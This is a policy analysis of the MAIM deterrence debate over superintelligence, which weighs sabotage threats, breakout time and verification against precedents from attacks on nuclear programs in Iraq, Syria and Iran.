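Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it, so the question is whether to manage the threats. If no one does, governments discover one another's limits during a crisis. Under MAIM, they would explain in advance what they fear, begin with mild responses, and keep talking as the technology changes. Critics at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that disrupting it is self-defense.

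Hendrycks and Khoja also present deterrence as the most realistic route to verification. In their view, governments will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage gives governments that reason and a means of enforcement. States might first rely on spying, then add location checks for chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They expect most states to prefer this to an all-out race that each side treats as a national emergency.

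Critics say deterrence needs redlines (clear thresholds that would trigger a response) and that AI progress is too gradual to have any. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity may well make a state more cautious about dangerous research, but it also makes openness less attractive, because a state that doesn't know where the threshold is can't be sure that inspectors will find its research below it.

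Governments may be less ready for sabotage than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would justify a preventive attack, but concedes that leaders might come to believe otherwise.

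Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%, so the probability that MAIM describes what will happen is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but 42% is high enough that a government would be wise to plan for sabotage.

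How much an explicit threat encourages hiding depends on what the other side already believes. If Chinese leaders already assume that the United States may attack their data centers, a public threat adds little to their fear, and a clear promise to spare ordinary sites could reduce it. If they have given little thought to an attack, the threat could lead them to start planning for one.

### Why MIRI wants agreements before states start hiding

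Barnett and Scher of MIRI are unsure whether a Threat of Sabotage regime would arise or last. They judge its stability partly by breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that its rivals permit. Rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond before it succeeds:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

For example, suppose a state's intelligence agencies need 60 days to notice a secret project and its government needs another 30 to disable it. If breakout takes 120 days, the government has a month to spare. If better algorithms cut breakout to 80 days, the government is 10 days too late, even though its intelligence is as good as before.

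States could widen the margin with more surveillance. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. States could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships after 1922. But AI that can automate research might make breakout time very short even with limited compute. Countries might have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones, and verifying that they had kept no copies would be difficult.

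Sabotage may also become less effective with use. Each side would strengthen its defenses and use up its existing methods, and might eventually run out. If cyber and covert methods ran out first, states would rely more on threatening physical strikes, which would give targets more reason to bury or disperse their compute.

For these reasons, Barnett and Scher want countries to agree early on measures against secrecy. Without such agreements, countries may be unable to trust that their rivals have no undetectable AI projects, which would undermine both a sabotage regime and a negotiated halt. If the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips immediately, a secret data center would become much less likely. If they started later, inspectors would have to reconstruct where years of untracked chips had gone. Barnett and Scher also raise the idea of banning data centers in bunkers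 and submarines.

David Abecassis, also of MIRI, objects that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. If the faster estimate is right, they would use transparency to enforce earlier redlines with wider safety margins. But earlier redlines would cover more data centers and more ordinary research, so inspectors would have more to check, and more owners would have to rely on a rival's promise not to attack compliant sites.

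### What would replace the threats?

Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Engineers can study whether a state could hide a frontier cluster, and researchers can measure how quickly automated research advances. It is harder to learn what Chinese and American leaders already expect from each other. History, as well as theory, bears on whether threatened states accept inspections or evade them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program, so Iran's response is a fair test of their argument.

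Even if the participants agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about what should replace MAIM, partly because some do not want a limit on training.

| Strategy | Policy toward a rival's AI | Policy for a state's own AI | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM, defended by Hendrycks and Khoja | Threaten to disable dangerous projects | Keep it visible and vulnerable | Could develop out of deterrence |
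| Resistance to MAIM, described by Wildeford and Delaney | Threaten massive retaliation for sabotage | Harden it and obscure its progress | Not part of the strategy |
| Resilient Equilibrium, proposed by Mazarr | Promise not to attack | Hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of it | Not part of the strategy |
| Halt, favored by Barnett and Scher | Restrict dangerous AI by agreement | Open it to monitoring | Central to the strategy |

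Mazarr proposes the most direct alternative to strike threats, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, try to keep pace with each other, and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. According to a summary that Mazarr asked ChatGPT to write and then endorsed, threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability." Yet Mazarr also wants the United States to make a preventive strike impossible, partly by hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure.

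Removing the threats would not be enough to give inspectors access. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own, and China could reasonably adopt the same policy. Each government would then know less about the other, even if both kept their promises not to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, continue in this direction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would not restrict the pace of AI progress. A state following it would not need to verify a limit on training, so it could accept concealment that would make the kind of agreement MIRI wants unworkable.

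In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman (Andrew Coe's co-author on the transparency-security trade-off) propose a narrower form of cooperation, because verifying limits on AI would expose so many secrets. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, perhaps through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders could check. This might help inspectors recognize a military system, but the label alone would not reveal the size of a civilian company's training run, which could be just as dangerous.

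Delaney argues that the choice between MAIM and an American race to superintelligence depends on judgments about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who favored MAIM might build data centers in remote places and forgo the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside and would have less need for missiles. Someone who favored the race might harden data centers in advance and invest in distributed training. Delaney recommends verification research to both, because it would keep an agreement possible if governments later decided they needed one.

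## What did nuclear programs do after they were attacked or threatened?

Nuclear programs are the closest precedent for strikes on data centers, because governments have opened nuclear sites to inspectors and rivals have bombed some of them. Israel destroyed an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981, and ten years later inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Researchers still disagree about how far the strike caused the secret enrichment program.

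### The reactor Israel destroyed

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a less suitable research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Estimates of Osirak's yearly plutonium output ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to the Israelis' 8, with Iraq's own scientists expecting 2 and the French 4, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would take two and a half years to produce by the Iraqi estimate and less than eight months by the Israeli one.

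Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the reactor. French technicians worked there and filed daily reports. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and burn extra fuel that only France supplied. Reiter concludes that someone would probably have noticed and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Skeptics at the time, including a former IAEA official, argued that inspectors would come at most once every two weeks and that Iraq could invent reasons to keep them out.

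In September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War, Iranian jets bombed Iraq's nuclear complex but hit only secondary buildings. Iraq then refused to admit IAEA inspectors for a few months, saying the plant was unsafe for visitors. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. The safety concern may have been real or a pretext, but either way a minor raid interrupted inspections.

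On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. It had not yet started up. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

### What Iraq had intended

In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase of the Osirak reactor "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Reiter therefore treats the reactor as part of a quest for the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with the scientists, and concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the raid. Its work toward a weapons capability was "both directionless and disorganized". Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how its scientists would need if Iraq later acquired a better, uninspected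 reactor.

The two accounts are compatible if Saddam wanted a bomb and the scientists had no real plan for making one. But if Osirak was only for practice, Iraq would eventually have needed secret facilities even without Israel's attack.

### The move to secret enrichment

Iraqi scientists had looked into uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb, before 1981. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq said its leaders decided to pursue enrichment only after the raid. They also decided to keep any uninspected work strictly secret. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to work on the program, which Jafar eventually ran. Jafar later told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without it.

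Iraq chose a method from the Second World War that uses large magnets to separate the useful form of uranium. The published literature explained it well, Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves, and the main equipment was not on international export control lists. At first Iraq also tried to replace Osirak but could not find a seller.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins and the world would assume that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended with it. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," Jafar reportedly said. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse industrial sites and to block heat that satellites might detect. It also taught them to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing, so they could rebuild quickly.

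Iraq had two motives for secrecy that are hard to separate. It wanted to avoid another raid, and it had to deceive the IAEA because a state in the NPT could not openly enrich uranium for a bomb. The second motive alone would have been enough to produce a hidden program. But blow-away walls are no use against inspectors, so at least some of the precautions were a response to air attack. Iraq said it had to "adopt new formulas" because international guarantees had failed to protect its facilities. Iraqi officials had an interest in blaming Israel, but the order of events supports their account.

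### How much the program grew

The most quoted figures for the program's growth come from Reiter, who credits them to Jafar and to Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. Albright and the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004) provide partial checks on these figures. The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

| Source | Around the time of the raid | By the 1991 Gulf War |
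|---|---|---|
| Hamza and Jafar, cited by Reiter | 400 scientists, $400 million | 7,000 scientists, $10 billion |
| Iraq Survey Group | At most several hundred staff in the new enrichment office (1982) | Several thousand staff |
| Albright | No estimate | More than $1 billion spent on enrichment |

Hamza is a disputed witness. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the program in its last years, called him a "professional liar". Albright, who once wrote an article with him, came to think that Hamza exaggerated. But the staff figure is probably about right, since the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The $10 billion figure is much less certain, because it is unclear whether the two sums are yearly budgets or totals, and Albright's covers only enrichment.

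Most of the program's growth also came long after the raid. The Iraq Survey Group dates Iraq's first serious steps toward a nuclear infrastructure to the late 1980s, near the end of the war with Iran, and Iraq said it formally decided to build weapons in 1988. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes years of infighting and missed deadlines between the raid and that decision. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. The raid therefore explains the program's secrecy and technical direction better than its eventual size, to which the war with Iran and Kamel's access to German suppliers also contributed.

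### What inspectors missed before 1991

Iraq did much of the early research in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood and where the IAEA was still monitoring reactor fuel. Many staff were uneasy working there because they remembered the bombing, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors at the time lacked the authority to demand more information and wider access. The IAEA believes the stronger powers it gained later would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha.

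American intelligence also missed a great deal. During the 1991 Gulf War, bombers struck most of Iraq's key nuclear sites but not its centrifuge research center at Rashdiya or the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat, because the Americans had not found them. Iraq also moved spent reactor fuel to pools of water on a farm during the bombing. An inspector interviewed for PNNL, an American government laboratory, recalled that satellites did not detect this at all.

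After the war, Iraq at first declared only the nuclear material it had already reported to the IAEA. Inspectors tracked the magnet equipment to military camps, where guards refused to let them in. When they photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance, the Iraqis fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq then admitted to the magnet program but still hid the extent of its centrifuge work and a crash effort, begun in 1990, to turn inspected reactor fuel into a bomb. After Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents.

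Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that inspectors, rather than bombing, ended Iraq's nuclear program. But the UN Security Council had imposed those inspections on Iraq after its defeat in war, and few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case that the raid on Osirak set back Iraq's nuclear program. He argues that without the reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to complete before the Gulf War. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far too high, and that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using the plutonium anyway. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower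 technical route but also made it far more determined to build a weapon, and that by 1991 it stood "on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability.

The word "threshold" may overstate how close Iraq was to a bomb. In early 1991 Iraq was running a single centrifuge on a test stand and producing micrograms of enriched uranium. Jafar estimated that Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

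This dispute matters less for verification, because Tamsett also accepts that the attack drove the program into secrecy. He counts this as a benefit, since scattering the work among secret sites made it harder to coordinate. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a state slows down its AI projects by protecting them. Both points may be right, but a slower program hidden from inspectors is a poor result for a government trying to confirm that a limit is being kept.

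### Studies of many attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009, published 2010) is a statistical analysis of when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. The published version covers 1941 to 2000 and only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It found that attackers acted when they feared what the target might do with a bomb, and that the risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* traces that fear mainly to a history of violent conflict between the two countries and an authoritarian government in the target. Every non-nuclear state that suffered such an attack was a non-democracy.

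In 2011 the same two political scientists published a study of the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when they were hardest to justify under international law. The study measures delay rather than secrecy, so it cannot show whether attacks make programs harder to inspect.

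Another wartime response was to move the targeted material. Allied commandos, saboteurs and bombers repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months, but the attacks continued, and in 1944 Germany tried to ship the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway. Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

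Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that is just starting may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find new suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and may want a bomb more than before. For states in between, the results are mixed. The hypothesis is plausible, but Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities (Norway, Osirak and Syria), too few to test it.

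Leaving Iran aside, Fuhrmann describes six countries whose nuclear sites someone seriously considered bombing but did not: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea. All six had nuclear weapons or later acquired them, while Iraq and Syria, which Israel did bomb, never did. Bombing may not explain the difference, because Iraq and Syria each depended on a single vulnerable facility, which made them attractive targets and probably also meant they were further from getting a weapon. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

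### Syria after 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria had already camouflaged the building and had not declared it, so the attack cannot have caused that secrecy. Afterward, Syria bulldozed what remained, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more. Inspectors who visited in 2008 found traces of uranium and said the building had resembled a reactor.

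There is no public evidence that Syria built a replacement for the reactor. Ramberg cites Syria as an example of how an attack can end a program if the target lacks the expertise to rebuild. It is the best case for those who favor strikes, because the attack seems to have left little to hide. But inspectors lost the chance to examine an intact reactor, which might have taught them much more about Syria's suppliers and plans.

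### Concessions under threat

Libya gave up its nuclear program in late 2003, months after American-led forces had invaded Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi may have acted partly out of fear that Libya would be next, but he also had little to lose. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results, and that staff left expensive equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would damage it. Libya was also among several states that offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. Threats and incentives therefore both gave Libya reason to disarm.

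Iraq's experience between 1998 and 2003 is more informative, because strikes and threats affected inspections differently in the same country. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programs, and did not return for almost four years. Iraq had already been obstructing them, but according to the Acronym Institute they left with "no key outstanding disarmament issues in the nuclear area". Albright calls the monitoring system that ended that month the most stringent in the history of nuclear inspections. As far as Fuhrmann could tell, the strikes hit only one plant relevant to the nuclear program, which housed machine tools.

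In late 2002, under threat of an American invasion, Iraq let the inspectors back in and gave them prompt access. But Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical, biological and missile programs, said Iraq's 12,000-page written declaration contained practically no new evidence. By January 2003 the IAEA had found no sign of current nuclear weapons work. The United States and its allies still invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed the IAEA's finding, concluding that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991.

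The threat of invasion made Iraq open up to inspectors after years of sanctions had failed to, but this did not save Saddam's government. Disarming did not save Gaddafi either. Western powers bombed Libya in 2011, during an uprising, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, but that may not reassure a government deciding whether to trust a similar offer.

In the early 1990s, inspections helped start the crisis over North Korea. The IAEA noticed irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked the UN Security Council to authorize special inspections. North Korea then announced it would leave the NPT. In 1994 the United States seriously considered attacking. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that American leaders "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". General Gary Luck warned that if the Americans bombed the reactor, North Korea would invade the South.

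The United States and North Korea instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return it would receive fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The United States had offered these benefits, and North Korea could threaten terrible damage of its own, though defenders of strike threats can argue that the prospect of war made both sides take the talks seriously. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment program, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had been able to verify the freeze at Yongbyon but learned little from this about undeclared sites elsewhere.

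South Africa's case shows that a state may find it easier to disclose a nuclear program once there is nothing left to attack. The Soviet Union considered bombing one of South Africa's key nuclear installations in the 1970s. Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections, writes that South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced in 1993 that they had existed.

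### Separating the threat from everything else

Attackers do not choose targets at random, which is the biggest problem in drawing lessons from these cases. Suppose 20 countries have nuclear programs, ten open and ten secretive, and attackers bomb five of the secretive ones. Even if the bombing changes nobody's behavior, all the attacked countries will be secretive, compared with a third of the others. The real targets were all authoritarian states in violent rivalries, which tend to be secretive anyway. Iraq's conduct before and after the raid is therefore more useful evidence than a comparison between countries.

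The before-and-after comparison has its own weakness, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done without the raid. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to start a secret program, but thinks the attack made Iraq start one sooner. Hamza partly supports this concession. He said IAEA restrictions were a reason for planning a small secret reactor, and he implied that the plans already existed in 1981, although Iraqi officials told inspectors otherwise.

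Governments also draw different lessons from attacks than from threats. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a declared Iraqi reactor under international inspection, and Iraq could not have saved it by offering more access. A government could reasonably conclude that openness offers no protection. Reiter writes that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all dispersed and concealed their nuclear facilities after 1981. In 2002, by contrast, Iraq faced a specific demand to admit inspectors and could hope to avoid war by agreeing. Osirak is therefore a better guide to how states would respond to the bombing of a declared data center than to a threat they could avert by complying.

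A few cases cannot show how often either kind of threat would work. Successful threats may also be missing from the record, because a state that quietly drops a project for fear of an attack leaves little evidence for historians to study.

Iraq's switch from plutonium to enrichment would be difficult to repeat with AI chips. Iraq could mine or import uranium ore and build much of the magnet equipment for enriching it. Most countries that lost a declared data center would have to buy or smuggle new chips, and inspectors would have few suppliers to watch. This applies less to China, which has its own chipmakers.

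## What happened to inspections in Iran after its nuclear sites were bombed?

Inspectors visited Iran's underground uranium-enrichment plant at Fordow on June 10, 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. As of early December 2026, no inspector had returned to Fordow or any other nuclear facility damaged in that campaign. Defenders of MAIM cite Iran as the precedent, and the case is unusually well documented because the IAEA reports every few months on what its inspectors can and cannot see.

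### Why Iran built Fordow inside a mountain

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the form used in reactors and bombs. By November 2009 its main plant, at Natanz, had nearly 8,700 of them, and inspectors had arrived there unannounced 31 times in under three years. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second, smaller plant. Four days later the United States, Britain and France exposed the site, in a mountain near the city of Qom, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. Iran may have declared the plant because it had learned that the three countries knew about it.

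Iran said it built Fordow because of the threat of attack. In a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), it wrote that Natanz was "among the targets threatened with military attacks" and that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" to keep working if bombs stopped production at Natanz. Iran's Passive Defence Organization had supposedly handed over one of several prepared shelters in the second half of 2007.

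The IAEA had reason to doubt that date. Satellite photographs showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the agency that design work on the plant began in 2006. The early construction fits Iran's account, since the shelter could have existed before it became a nuclear site, but the reported design work does not. Fear of attack can explain why Iran chose a mountain site and kept it secret, but so can a wish to make bomb material unobserved, and Iran may have had both motives.

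Iran had also loosened its own disclosure rules. In 2003 it agreed to tell the IAEA about any new facility as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped applying this rule in March 2007, some months before it says it chose Fordow, and returned to an older rule that required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran planned to open Fordow in 2011, so under the older rule notice was not yet overdue. The IAEA said that the newer rule still applied and that Iran had broken it. It also said the discovery of Fordow made it less confident that Iran had no other undeclared sites.

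The mountain above Fordow made the plant harder to bomb but did not keep inspectors out. The plant stopped being secret in 2009. Inspectors saw every part of it that October, before any centrifuges arrived, and were still visiting more than 15 years later.

### What inspectors could still see by June 2025

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers gave the IAEA its best view of Iran's nuclear program. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years and to let inspectors in daily if they asked. It capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and the agency continuously monitored the workshops that made the main centrifuge parts.

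The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments step by step. In December 2020, days after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying them altogether unless Iran got relief from sanctions. The government did so in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran produced.

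By 2025, the IAEA could count Iran's uranium much better than its centrifuges. Inspectors could still enter the declared plants under the NPT, and in the 17 days before the strikes they visited all three working enrichment plants, which held more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency estimated that on June 13 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors had checked all but 8 kilograms of the 60% material. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its measure of the amount needed for one weapon, so the 60% material would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6).

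Iran's relations with the IAEA were already poor before the attacks. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that a long agency investigation ended in May 2025 with clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit program. On June 12 the agency's board found Iran in breach of these obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would open a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate inspection. The agency planned the inspection for June 13 but canceled it when Israel attacked that day.

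### The strikes of June 2025

The United States joined Israel's attacks on June 22, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel's attacks continued until June 24. The two countries' strikes damaged seven declared facilities that held nuclear material: the three working enrichment plants, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. They also hit an unfinished reactor, a heavy-water plant, and centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan.

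No outside inspector has examined the damage on the ground. The IAEA judged from satellite photographs that bombs had directly hit the underground halls at Natanz, and it expected "very significant damage" at Fordow. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months, while the director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

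The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that Albright founded, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. It saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

Some of these estimates measure different things. The centrifuges that were running in June 2025 probably no longer work, but how soon Iran could enrich again depends partly on how many spare machines and parts it kept elsewhere. The IAEA had been unable to count these spares since 2021, and that loss of access also made it harder to judge what the strikes achieved.

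The IAEA and Western powers believe most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material. Iran has not reported where the uranium is.

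### Iran's terms for letting inspectors back

The IAEA first halted inspections, with Iran's agreement, because its staff could not work safely during the bombing. By the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. One condition is that Iran's nuclear facilities be assured of protection, according to *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, from the Iranian news agency IMNA.

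Access then partly recovered. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. UN sanctions returned later that month. On November 20 the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, so the board's demand was at most part of the reason for ending it.

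By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into 12 of its 13 undamaged declared facilities at least once since the bombing, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the eight damaged facilities or the new plant at Isfahan.

The attack is the most likely reason Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged facilities, because it had admitted them to the same enrichment plants days before the bombing. Iran may have had other reasons, since the damaged facilities included its most sensitive ones. Debris and safety problems could also explain some of the delay, but by November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were telling the board that no technical obstacle remained.

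In a letter of February 2, 2026, Iran told the IAEA that past attacks and "the continuation of threats" made normal inspections impossible, and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. The agency replied that Iran could not make its treaty obligations depend on the threats being removed. Iran has an obvious interest in blaming its attackers, but the problem it raised is real. The IAEA can insist on access to sites but cannot promise that nobody will bomb them. Only the United States and Israel could give that assurance, and they attacked again 26 days after Iran's letter.

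### Did inspectors help the attackers?

Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel and of giving the attackers a pretext. Alvira (2026) recounts in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that Iran also accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of partiality. Grossi replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report contained little that was new.

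One incident helps explain Iran's suspicion. After inspecting Fordow on May 14, 2025, IAEA inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the site. The IAEA returned the pages on May 26 and told Iran that it regretted the oversight. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency maintains that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that there was no breach of confidentiality. The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the pages were returned. Iran later barred the two inspectors involved, which the agency called unjustified.

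No public evidence shows that these pages, or any other IAEA records, guided the strikes. The attackers probably didn't need them. By 2009 several governments already had detailed information about Fordow's design. They gave it to the agency, and inspectors found that it matched the plant.

Keeping inspectors away from the new Isfahan plant apparently did not protect it either. Iran says the plant was attacked, even though the IAEA never learned its precise location. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the Institute for Science and International Security says it believes Iran intended to put the plant in a tunnel complex that the war heavily damaged.

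Still, Iran cannot easily check what happens to information once it leaves the country, and a government that has just been bombed is unlikely to give the inspectors the benefit of the doubt. The accusation can therefore damage inspections even if it is false.

### A second war and deeper tunnels

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 26, 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. They planned technical talks in Vienna for the following week. On February 28 the United States and Israel launched a new war, during which Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf. At Natanz, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that a heavy-water plant at Khondab and a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor were badly damaged.

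Inspections stopped again, and this time even the undamaged sites mostly stayed closed to inspectors. The exception was Bushehr, where inspectors returned in June. An attack on a site therefore doesn't always end inspections there, though Iran probably had less to hide at Bushehr, a power station, than at an enrichment plant.

In June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum with broad principles for ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), and Grossi expected wider inspections to follow. These had not begun by November, when Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses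 concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

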